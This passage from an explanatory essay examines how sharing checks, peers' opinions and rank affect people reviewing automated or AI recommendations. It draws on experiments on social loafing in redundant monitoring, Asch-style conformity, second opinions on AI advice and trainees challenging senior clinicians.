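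Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, designed an experiment that could compare a pair's combined checking with one person's. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that made 144 successive diagnoses of reaction chambers. For example, the system might display a message that a chamber was too hot and that it would lower the temperature. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening two raw readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen, so not checking meant accepting the diagnosis.

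Some participants did all of this alone. Others met a partner and learned that they shared responsibility for the monitoring, while each remained solely responsible for their own other two tasks. A partition separated the partners, and they could not talk. The researchers told them that only the team's performance would be evaluated and that a failure caught by one partner would count for both.

| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Left unchecked |
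|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 112.3 | 22% |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 | 41% |
| A pair, counting a check by either member | 125.0 | 13% |
| Two independent people without loafing (calculated) | 137.0 | 5% |

The last row is calculated from the first. A person alone skipped 22 percent of the diagnoses, so two people who skipped at that rate independently would both skip 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5 percent. Together they would check about 95 percent, compared with 78 percent for one person. The real pairs achieved about half of that gain. Each member did 25 percent fewer checks than a person working alone, and the pair covered only 11 percent more diagnoses than one person did.

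Even that gain was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that the second person had not made the system more reliable. But with so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The pairs left about 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for a person alone, and a plant manager might think that difference justifies paying a second person.

More worryingly, people in pairs checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. Most of the pairs' advantage had gone after the first eight minutes of the 48-minute session. Real shifts last much longer, and nobody knows whether the decline would continue.

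Participants in pairs did not report being less motivated than those working alone, and they rated their own performance about as highly. So if reviewers became less careful, a manager might not find out by asking them.

Checking less is not always a mistake. The automated system in this experiment never failed, so no skipped check let an error through. The participants also had two other tasks, and leaving some of the monitoring to a partner may have been a sensible way to make time for them. Cymek and colleagues did not report performance on those tasks, so it is unclear whether participants used the time they saved to work on them.

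When the automation does make mistakes, skipping checks changes a reviewer's measured sensitivity (d′) and acceptance threshold (c). Suppose reviewers who check always spot a wrong output but mistakenly reject 1 percent of right outputs. At the solo rate of checking, a reviewer would accept 22 percent of wrong outputs, giving a d′ of 3.1 and a c of −0.8. At the rate for people in pairs, the reviewer would accept 41 percent, giving a d′ of 2.5 and a c of −1.1. The reviewer would seem less able to tell right outputs from wrong ones and more inclined to accept, although neither their skill nor their opinion of the AI had changed.

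### Individual feedback

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) then tested how many failures people find. In two experiments, participants again monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, while others expected feedback on their own performance afterwards.

Participants who expected only a team result checked less and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, these pairs did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so their pairs did better than one person.

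Two partners can find more failures than one person working alone, even if each finds 25 percent fewer than that person would. If a person alone finds a share h of the failures and each partner independently finds 0.75h, the pair finds 1 − (1 − 0.75h)². When h is 60 percent, the pair finds about 70 percent. The advantage disappears only when h reaches about 89 percent. So the people working alone were probably very good at the task, or the partners often missed the same failures. The comparison may also have been too imprecise to detect a small gain.

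Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, offers a free-rider model that helps explain why individual feedback matters. A free rider benefits from other people's work without contributing a full share. In the model, n people look for the same error, and each chooses a probability q of missing it. Missing fewer errors takes more effort, which has a cost c(q). An error is present with probability p, and if everyone misses it, each person suffers a loss B. Each person therefore settles on the q at which

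p · qⁿ⁻¹ · B = −c′(q).

The right-hand side is the extra effort needed to make q slightly smaller. The left-hand side is the benefit of that effort, and it includes qⁿ⁻¹ because a person's care makes a difference only when all the others have missed the error. As the team grows, the others are less likely to all miss it, so each person makes less effort.

Whether a second reviewer still makes the team more reliable depends on how quickly the required effort rises as the miss rate falls. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10 percent of errors. If each halving of the miss rate takes twice as much extra effort as the one before, two reviewers will each let their own rate rise to about 22 percent. Together they will miss about 4.6 percent, which is better than one reviewer but well above the 1 percent they would miss if each still missed only 10 percent. If each halving takes the same extra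 effort, both will let their rates rise to about 32 percent, and together they will miss 10 percent, the same as one reviewer alone. Adding a second reviewer would increase the team's miss rate only if each halving took less extra effort than the one before, which seems unlikely for a task that depends on attention.

In this model, people care only about the shared loss and their own effort, which resembles the instructions to the Berlin pairs whose individual results did not count. Individual feedback adds a reason to be careful that does not shrink as the team grows, because people who miss an error will hear about it even if a colleague catches it. Professional pride might have a similar effect. But if team members divide the blame for a failure among themselves, B becomes smaller for each of them and the model predicts even less effort.

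Dividing the work is another way to stop people from leaving it to each other. *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares a city whose safety depends on the lowest point of its wall with one that has several walls, of which only the highest matters. Two reviewers who both read every scan are like the several walls, since one good check is enough. If they split the scans between them, neither can leave a scan to the other, but any miss is final, just as a single wall fails at its lowest point.

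In the Berlin data, the two members of a pair did about 169 checks between them to cover 125 diagnoses, because both checked about 44 of them. If they had divided the diagnoses and each checked at the solo rate, about 112 checks would have covered 112 diagnoses. Double-checking therefore took about 50% more checks to cover 13 more diagnoses.

### Checking after someone else

The Berlin partners worked at the same time and could not see each other's results, whereas in many workplaces the second person starts from the first person's work.

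Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied pairs in which a second person inspected the quality of chemical products after the first. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study from the same university, the second inspectors checked less and less often when they could see that the first made almost no errors. They then missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

Seeing the first inspector's record gave the second inspectors good reason to expect little from their own work. Hiding that record might therefore help, since they would have less evidence that checking is pointless. But it would also prevent them from working harder when the first inspector is poor. They might do so if they saw the record, since people tend to loaf more when a co-worker performs well.

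The hypothetical radiologist with a colleague at the next screen reads the scan first, so this case is closer to that of the pairs who worked in parallel. The colleague may later see the accepted "no bleeding" result and assume the radiologist has checked it carefully.

An AI can also take the place of the first inspector. *Lean back or lean in?* reports an experiment in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and students had to move a small window across each board to see it clearly, so the researchers could record how much of it they looked at. In one condition, students worked alone. In the other, a robot arm appeared to have inspected the boards first and marked the defects it found.

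The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the last. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it showed.

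If that is right, a record of what reviewers open or look at can overstate how carefully they check. The chemical plant experiment may then have underestimated loafing, because opening both readings counted as a full check, however briefly a participant looked at the numbers.

The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. Students working alone had found them throughout the session, while those with the robot had seen none until the last block. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, even if nobody shares the task. Someone reviewing an AI that makes few mistakes is in the same situation, so the problem matters in practice whether or not loafing is the cause.

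The robot still helped a great deal. It missed 5 of 96 defects, or about 5 percent, and students who worked with it found 66 percent of those, so together the robot and a student would miss about 1.8 percent of all defects. If the student had searched as well as those working alone, without depending on the robot, the pair would have missed only 0.8 percent, or roughly half as many. Assuming that the five critical defects were typical, a student without the robot would have missed about 16 percent, about nine times as many as the pair.

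An experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) found no loafing in people's performance. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls, both alone and with a human or robot partner, in either order. They filled as many bags with a partner as without one and made no more mistakes, although those with a robot tended to say that they had made less effort. A colleague can see how many bags someone has filled, but cannot easily tell how carefully an inspector who finds nothing has searched.

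Neither of these robot experiments had two people checking an AI together. A reviewer who shares the checking can rely on both the software and a colleague. If the software is usually right and the colleague is known to be careful, the reviewer has two reasons to think that one more check will make no difference.

### When adding people makes a system less reliable

Sagan's argument goes further than the Berlin results because it allows that a team may perform worse than one person. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warns that extra guards could increase the danger they are meant to reduce.

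One of Sagan's examples assumes that a single guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the outcome depends heavily on how the 15 percent applies. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, large teams do much better. The table shows the results for both versions, assuming the guards' failures are otherwise independent.

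| Number of guards | Each guard, losing 15 points per addition | Team | Each guard, multiplied by 0.85 per addition | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, the team works best with two guards. With four guards it is barely better than one guard alone, and with six it is useless. In Bunn's version, the team improves until there are five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn considers the second version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently do not think that each guard becomes completely ineffective once there are more than a handful.

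The Berlin experiments suggest that adding a second person can reduce each person's checking more than Sagan assumed. The share of diagnoses that each person checked fell from 78 to 59 percent when a partner joined, a drop of 19 percentage points, or about a quarter. But the experiments tested no more than two people together, so they cannot show how a third or fourth would affect checking.

Older research on physical effort gives some reason to doubt that effort declines steadily as a group grows. Ingham et al. (1974) had people pull a rope in groups of one to six. Average individual performance dropped significantly as the group grew to two or three people, but hardly changed with a fourth, fifth or sixth. To rule out poor coordination as the cause, they also had people pull alone while believing that others were pulling with them. If checking follows the same pattern, most of the drop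 in effort comes with the first one or two colleagues, and larger teams should regain some of the lost reliability. This is only weak evidence, though, because pulling a rope is very unlike reading a scan.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's reasoning in a computer simulation of a guard force. Shirking made the force less efficient but did not by itself reduce security as the force grew. Security fell when each new guard also brought a risk of a fault that could defeat the whole force, such as a guard secretly working for the attackers, and shirking then made the damage worse. For people reviewing AI output, a comparable fault would be anything that misleads all of them at once.

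Sagan also warns that a backup can encourage people to take greater risks. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, four senior managers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. According to passages from Sagan that Farnam Street reproduces, they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal would hold if the first one failed. The cold had weakened both seals. Others explain the decision by pressure to launch or by NASA's gradual acceptance of known faults, so the second seal may not have been the reason. But a hospital could take a similar risk if it gave doctors less time for each scan, or bought a less accurate tool, because two people would be checking every result.

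Bunn proposed addressing the uncertainty with data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already staged to test their guards. The results could help show how the size of a guard force affects its performance. But guards know when a test is under way, so they are unlikely to shirk during one. A hospital could avoid this problem more easily by adding old scans with known AI errors to the ordinary workload without telling doctors which ones they were. It could then compare how many errors one doctor catches with how many two doctors catch, and record each doctor's misses separately.

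## How colleagues' opinions and habits pull a reviewer toward or away from the AI

A colleague can change a reviewer's decision without doing any of the checking. They might give an opinion on the case, as when a radiologist walking past the screen says that a faint line looks like blood. They might also describe a habit, and perhaps an attitude to AI, by saying that nobody in the department pays attention to the tool that detects bleeding.

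Either remark could lead the reviewer to overrule the tool, but only the remark about the line contains information about this scan. That remark can therefore improve the reviewer's sensitivity, while the remark about the department's habits is more likely to shift the acceptance threshold.

### Asch's line experiments

The best-known experiments on how other people's answers influence a person's own involved no AI. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male college students who sat in a classroom and looked at two cards. One card had a single vertical line, and the other had three, one of them the same length as the first. The students took turns saying aloud which line matched, a task that people get wrong less than 1 percent of the time under ordinary conditions.

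Only one student in each group was a real participant. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 participants went along with that answer 36.8 percent of the time. About a quarter never did, while a few did nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how psychologists present such findings, objects that teachers usually emphasize the conformity, although most answers were independent.

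Participants gave the wrong answer 3.6 percent of the time when they faced one opponent, 13.6 percent with two, and 31.8 percent with three. Larger majorities, of up to 15 people, raised the error rate little further.

Participants made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room answered correctly. A dissenter who answered incorrectly also helped. When the majority chose a moderately wrong line and one dissenter chose a line that was even further off, participants' errors fell to 9 percent. A dissenter whose answer was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's helped less, reducing the majority's effect by about a third.

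When a truthful partner joined the majority after six rounds, participants yielded about as often as if they had never had a partner. They yielded less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment. A reviewer might similarly lose the benefit of a colleague's support if the colleague first shares the reviewer's doubts about an AI result and then drops them.

Researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Bond and Smith's *Culture and conformity* gathered 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023) still found conformity in a version with 210 people at the University of Bern, where participants gave the wrong answer 33 percent of the time, or 25 percent if they were paid for correct answers.

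However, money does not always make people more independent. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 participants heard two others give wrong answers before trying to identify people they had seen. A cash reward for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. That sample was small, but Bhanot and Williamson also found, in an online trivia test with 391 people, that payment made participants choose the most popular answer more often. Judging a faint line on a head scan is much more like the hard task, so the seriousness of a missed bleed might make a radiologist rely on colleagues more.

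### Going along for the evidence or to fit in

These results make sense if people follow others for more than one reason. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished following others for evidence (informational influence) from following them to fit in (normative influence). People rewarded for accuracy have reason to copy others who probably know better, but to ignore others when the answer is obvious.

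Asch's interviews contain signs of both. Some participants quickly decided that the group was right. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide it. Many suspected the majority was following the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway.

Asking for a private answer helps separate the two influences. According to the textbook *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally produces private acceptance, a real change of opinion. A radiologist persuaded by a colleague's reading should therefore give the same answer on a confidential form as they did aloud, while one who was only avoiding an argument should write their original opinion. The test isn't perfect, because someone who has just answered aloud may want to stay consistent on paper.

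A hospital would need a different remedy for each influence. If radiologists mostly go along to fit in, a confidential form could reveal the doubts they keep to themselves. If they change their minds because they trust the colleague, they will repeat the colleague's mistake on the form, so the hospital would have to record each radiologist's opinion before anyone speaks.

Informational influence is often reasonable, and for a yes-or-no question a short calculation shows how much of it is justified. Suppose that the AI is right with probability κ and a colleague with probability m, and that their errors are independent. Before the reviewer's own reading enters into it, the odds that the AI is right are

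κ / (1 − κ) × m / (1 − m) if the colleague agrees with the AI, and

κ / (1 − κ) × (1 − m) / m if the colleague disagrees.

Suppose the bleeding tool is right in 90 percent of cases and the passing radiologist in 80 percent. The odds in favour of the tool start at 9 to 1. The radiologist's agreement multiplies those odds by four, raising the probability that the tool is right to 97 percent, while disagreement divides them by four, lowering it to 69 percent. One dissenting colleague is therefore a good reason to look again, but not to overrule the tool without further evidence. If two colleagues independently disagree with the tool, the probability falls to 36 percent, but if the second is only repeating the first, it stays at 69 percent. Mistaking repetition for independent evidence can lead to an information cascade as opinions pass from person to person.

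### A second opinion on the AI's answer

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested how people respond to a peer's view of a case when an AI has also given one. Participants recruited online read 20 film reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. An AI gave an answer for every review and was right on 15. Earlier, 34 other people had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers, and the researchers used some of their judgements as second opinions.

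The first experiment had 428 participants. One group saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups also saw a peer's answer, taken from people who had agreed with the AI on roughly 77, 50 or 30 percent of the reviews. Participants did not answer before seeing the AI's answer, so overreliance here includes wrong answers they would have given without it.

Second opinions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance in all three groups. With the peers who agreed with the AI most often, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so over 20 reviews these shifts amount to 0.6 fewer wrong acceptances and 0.9 more wrong rejections. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. If the shifts stayed the same size with other systems, second opinions like these would improve accuracy only when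 the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

Lu and colleagues also modelled what happened on individual reviews. The table converts their estimates into rates for a typical participant and review when peers usually agreed with the AI, and adds the corresponding sensitivity (d′) and acceptance threshold (c).

| What the participant saw | Matches the AI when it is right | Matches the AI when it is wrong | d′ | c |
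|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 87% | 79% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| The AI's answer and a peer who agreed | 83% | 71% | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's answer and a peer who disagreed | 67% | 55% | 0.3 | −0.3 |

A peer's disagreement made participants much less willing to follow the AI, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so it raised their threshold for accepting advice without changing their sensitivity to whether the advice was correct. Disagreement could still improve decisions if peers objected mainly when the AI was wrong, because most of the extra rejections would then be of wrong recommendations. But participants did little to sort good objections from bad ones themselves. They saw only the peer's verdict, without a reason. Lu and colleagues suggest also showing the peer's reasoning, which participants could check against the review.

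The peers who disagreed most with the AI were also poor judges. They matched it on about 6 of the 20 reviews, so even if they were right on all of those and on the five the AI got wrong, they were right on only about 11, barely better than chance. Yet these peers reduced overreliance more than peers who usually agreed with the AI, and participants who saw their answers were more confident in their own correct decisions than people who saw the AI alone. Asch's participants likewise became more independent of the majority when someone else dissented, even when the dissenter's answer was further from the truth than the majority's.

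Participants who saw a peer agree with the AI were, if anything, slightly less willing to follow it than those who never saw a peer's answer. By the earlier calculation, agreement should have made them more willing. Even the most agreeable peers contradicted the AI on about one review in four, and seeing this may have lowered participants' general opinion of the AI enough to cancel the reassurance they got from each agreement.

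A second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the source of the opinion mattered by attributing it to a peer for some participants and to a second AI for others. The stated source made no significant difference to overreliance or underreliance. This points to informational influence, since people are unlikely to follow a second AI for fear of its disapproval. But the peers in these experiments were anonymous strangers who had answered earlier and would never learn what the participant decided, unlike a colleague at the next desk, who will learn of the decision and may take it personally.

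### Asking for the opinion

Most of the harm in the first two experiments came from peers who contradicted the AI when it was right. Lu and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, with 336 participants, in which people saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. About a third of those who had the button clicked it at least once.

The researchers compared participants who used a button to ask for peers' opinions with participants who had no button but were similar in age, education and other characteristics. Among the 31 who asked high-agreement peers, overreliance was 47 percent, compared with 61 percent for their matches, and underreliance did not rise significantly. Among the 44 who asked low-agreement peers, overreliance fell but underreliance rose.

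The result for high-agreement peers is promising but is based on few people. Someone who asks for a second opinion may already doubt the AI, and matching people by age or education does not ensure that they doubt it equally. Those who asked high-agreement peers for an opinion also did so only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51 percent of reviews) than when it was right (47 percent).

Lu and colleagues found more underreliance among everyone who had a button for requesting a second opinion than among everyone who didn't, though most people with the button never pressed it. Perhaps the offer led people to think the AI's recommendation needed a second opinion. A hospital that adds a "consult a colleague" button beside an AI's result could give its doctors the same impression.

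### What other doctors prescribed

Medical decisions often have no single right answer, so colleagues' choices are a natural guide. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each choose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 cases of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's details. In others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation.

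Fluid doses differed from those prescribed for the same patients without any advice by an average of 70 millilitres an hour when doctors saw their peers' doses, 90 when they saw the AI's, and 85 when the AI's came with an explanation. The vasopressor results had a similar pattern. The shifts were statistically significant for the AI, with or without the explanation, but not for the peers.

The evidence for Nagendran and colleagues' conclusion that the AI was the more influential source is weaker than it sounds. A significant shift in one condition and a non-significant shift in another do not establish that the two shifts differ, and 70 is not far from 90. The peers' doses were also real prescriptions, so they differed in size from the AI's suggestions. Doctors cannot shift as far toward a dose that is already close to their own, and one doctor's dose may well be close to another's.

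The weight of advice corrects for this by dividing the shift by the distance to the advice. If the peers' dose was 100 millilitres an hour away from a doctor's own and the AI's was 200 away, shifts of 70 toward the peers and 90 toward the AI would give weights of 0.70 and 0.45, so the peers would have influenced the doctor more. These distances are invented, but they show why we can't tell from the raw shifts alone which source the doctors trusted more.

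No doctor saw both peers' doses and the AI's dose for the same patient, so the experiment also cannot show whether doctors would follow their peers or the AI when the two conflict. Doctors in training later rated how useful it would be to see both together at an average of 2.98 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 2.39. No dose was known to be correct, so none of these shifts can be classed as overreliance or underreliance.

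### When using the AI is normal

Lu et al. and Nagendran et al. studied peers' views of a case. Other researchers have studied whether peers use AI at all.

*Would I regret being different?* asked people to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market report. The employee looks around the office to see whether others usually ask an AI tool or a senior analyst for help, and then picks one of the two. The client dislikes the report. The 245 participants rated how much they would regret the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for participants who had observed their colleagues:

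| What the employee did | Colleagues usually ask the analyst | Colleagues usually use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Asked the analyst | 3.13 | 3.10 |

Using the AI led to more regret than asking the analyst in either office, but the gap narrowed from 1.20 points to 0.72 where colleagues also used the AI. It narrowed only because people who used the AI felt less regret there, while those who asked the analyst felt about the same whether or not their colleagues did too. So when colleagues habitually use AI, people seem to feel less to blame for using it, but not much pressure to do so. Other participants observed a superior instead of colleagues, and this made no significant difference to regret.

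Almog's model of visible reliance offers one way to interpret this. If colleagues use the AI too, a worker may expect a smaller penalty, λ, for each visible switch to the AI's answer, and so accept more of its recommendations. The regret experiment did not test whether workers accept more recommendations, because participants read about a choice that had already turned out badly instead of making one themselves. Regret after a failure is also only one of several things that could influence someone still deciding.

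The strength of the effect may depend on the setting. *Would I regret being different?* builds on experiments by Bogard and Shu (2022). In those about medical decisions and sports, departing from the norm mattered more than using an algorithm, and people who followed a norm of using the algorithm came to prefer it. In the consulting scenario, the dislike of AI weakened but did not reverse.

In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), participants solved timed mazes for money and could choose to pay for help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Learning that others had adopted the algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. Accuracy is the better guide to whether the help is worth buying, but people may assume that earlier users had already found out whether it was.

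Alexander and colleagues found that participants who adopted the algorithm after hearing about other users were more mentally engaged with the maze and performed better than those who adopted it without any information about it. Knowing about a colleague's habit may therefore affect how carefully people work as well as how readily they accept help. Still, choosing to buy a tool is different from deciding whether to accept one of its answers. A radiologist whose whole department uses the bleeding tool may readily switch it on but still overrule it on a particular scan.

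### A human majority compared with an AI

An AI can also take the place of Asch's majority. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without any influence. The others first heard answers from a human majority, an AI that stated only its choice, or an AI that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what people normally consider right.

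The human majority consisted of six actors on a video call, and the participant spoke after hearing four of them. The AI was a set of synthetic-voice recordings that a hidden assistant played at the right moments. Everyone answered aloud, then wrote an answer on an individual form.

| Source of the answers | Deviation index | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 1.12 | 56.15% |
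| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

Venerina and colleagues interpret a lower index as more conformity. On that reading, the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and the AI without reasons influenced them less. But the paper describes the index as the average distance from "predicted" answers derived from the control group. Taken literally, a low score would then mean that participants answered much like people under no influence, which is the reverse of conformity. The paper also defines a simple conformity rate, the share of the 12 dilemmas on which participants agreed with the unusual answer, but presents its results as the index instead. It also doesn't say whether the index uses spoken or written answers, which could differ greatly in the human group.

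More than half of the answers people gave aloud in front of the human majority differed from what they wrote, a strong sign of normative influence. That share is higher than the 38 percent conformity Franzen and Mader found on political questions, although the two figures measure different things. With the AI, people almost always wrote what they had said. One participant who heard the AI give no reasons explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

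Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI that gave reasons changed people's minds, while the human majority mostly changed what people said. The small mismatch in the AI groups is consistent with this, but it would also be small if the AI had not influenced anyone. The case for a real change of mind therefore depends on the index. The actors also gave no reasons, and a human majority that explained itself might have changed more written answers too.

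Unanimity can matter even when no other person is involved. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people make predictions about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and then showed them advice from one, three or five AIs. Adding AIs barely changed how much people relied on the majority's advice, but people relied on it more when the AIs were unanimous. When all five contradicted a participant's first answer about reoffending, participants switched 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when one of the five dissented. A single dissenter also reduced switching in predictions about dating, but not significantly in predictions about income. Some of this is sensible, since an answer that several AIs agree on is more likely to be right. But the similarity to Asch's results suggests that unanimity can persuade people even when they have no disapproval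 to fear.

A hospital reviewer may face a harder conflict when the AI is right but every colleague in the room thinks it is wrong. None of these experiments created that situation with live colleagues. Venerina and colleagues tested the effects of the majority and the AI on separate groups. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, each reviewer who saw a correct AI contradicted saw it contradicted by only one peer, a stranger who was not present.

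Asch's work suggests that a correct AI could help a reviewer resist mistaken colleagues, as a truthful partner helped his participants resist a mistaken majority. But the participants felt warmth toward the partner and said the partner gave them confidence, and an AI may not provide the same social support. An experiment could test this by asking reviewers to answer aloud and then privately on a form. If they sided with their colleagues aloud and with the AI on the form, the AI would have convinced them without making it any easier to disagree openly.

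## How rank changes whose word counts against the AI's

A colleague of equal rank can persuade a reviewer or make disagreement awkward, but a superior can also give orders and may write the reviewer's next appraisal. This difference in standing, called the authority gradient, can lead a reviewer to accept a doubtful AI recommendation because the head of department favours it. It can also stop a trainee who has spotted an error from telling a higher-ranking reviewer.

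Rank affected whose word counted in hospitals long before they had AI. In most experiments on this, the faulty recommendation is a superior's own order, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. But they measure how often people who have noticed a mistake speak up, which matters for any kind of oversight.

### Noticing a superior's mistake and saying so

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) describes a randomised trial with 55 medical students. The students learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it, and each then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 of them, for example by saying that their opinion was important, and told the other 27 to follow instructions and keep their questions for another time. The surgeon later made a deliberate mistake by telling every student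 to cut without burning first.

Among the encouraged students, 82 percent questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 30 percent of the discouraged ones. With so few students, the true gap could be from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 would be a large effect for a few sentences of conversation. The surgeon's rank was the same for both groups, so willingness to challenge a superior depends on how the superior behaves as well as on rank. No group had a neutral surgeon, so it is unclear whether the encouragement helped more than the discouragement hurt.

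In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) watched how 59 trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics responded to a more drawn-out mistake. Each trainee came alone to help a senior physician, played by an actor, who was struggling to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. The physician kept trying as the simulated patient's blood oxygen fell, and dismissed questions and offers of help. The researchers counted only direct challenges, such as telling the physician to stop.

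Thirty-eight students (64 percent) made a direct challenge and 21 did not. According to Violato and colleagues, all of them realised that the patient was in danger. On average, the 21 asked a question or made a suggestion four times and read the oxygen level aloud five times. Students who challenged did each three times, but their simulations were shorter. In *Facing hierarchy*, a study of eight obstetrics residents whose supervisor made a dangerous decision, some residents similarly only reported clinical information, while others presented the facts in a way meant to sway the supervisor. If a hospital logged only formal objections to an AI's output, people who hinted like this would appear to have noticed nothing.

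The actor could also answer objections with the line "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." Some students backed away from the bed when they heard it. Others used it to press their case, and one replied that everyone was responsible for the patient. All 21 students who never challenged the physician heard the line, but so did 28 of those who challenged the physician. The line's effect is unknown because the actor did not use it at random.

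For about half of the students, a second actor played the patient's distressed sister, who questioned both the student and the physician. Violato and colleagues expected her presence to overload the students and reduce challenges, but challenges increased.

| Students | Challenged with the sister present | Challenged without her |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory therapy | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Paramedic | 8 of 9 | 7 of 10 |
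| All | 25 of 29 (86%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

The difference was statistically clear only for the respiratory therapy students. The sister may have made the danger feel more urgent, or made doing nothing as embarrassing as contradicting the physician. Either way, someone with no rank seems to have offset much of the physician's authority. The experiment did not involve an AI, but a relative at the bedside might make a junior doctor more willing to question an AI recommendation that a senior colleague has endorsed.

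Training people to speak up has had less effect. A week before the simulation, half the students wrote about how obedience can cause medical errors and how they would prevent one. They challenged the physician no more often than students who had written about a holiday or a hobby. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, likewise found that a workshop on the subject did not make anaesthesiologists speak up more in a simulation.

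People may also obey because they take rank as evidence that an order is right. In a 1966 study by Hofling and colleagues, an unknown "doctor" telephoned nurses on real wards and ordered an excessive dose of a drug. A psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that 21 of the 22 nurses would have given it. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of those who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The others had failed to check and never noticed it. Rank and Jacobson repeated the study in 1977 using the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and JoVE's *Obedience* reports that fewer complied when they could discuss the order with others.

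A simple inequality shows how these influences combine. A junior who cares about both the patient and their own position will object when

w × s × B > C.

Here w is the chance the order is wrong, s is the chance that objecting changes it, B is the harm the change would prevent, and C is the harm to the junior from objecting. Suppose B is 100 times C. If half of all objections succeed, the junior should speak up when w is more than 2 percent. With a superior who changes the order after only one objection in 20, w has to exceed 20 percent. If that superior also makes C five times as large, w has to exceed 100 percent, so the junior never objects.

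A superior who backs an AI's recommendation can affect w, s and C at once. But the endorsement is a good reason to lower w only if the superior has looked at the case. A superior who merely repeats the AI's output adds authority but no evidence.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors reacted to AI advice with another person in the room. The same research group had earlier compared the influence of an AI with that of other doctors' prescriptions. In the 2025 study, 38 intensive-care doctors entered a simulated ward one at a time. The ward had a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart, a screen showing the AI's advice, and a researcher playing the bedside nurse.

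Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior's help (or a second opinion, if they were already senior). They then saw the AI's recommended doses and answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

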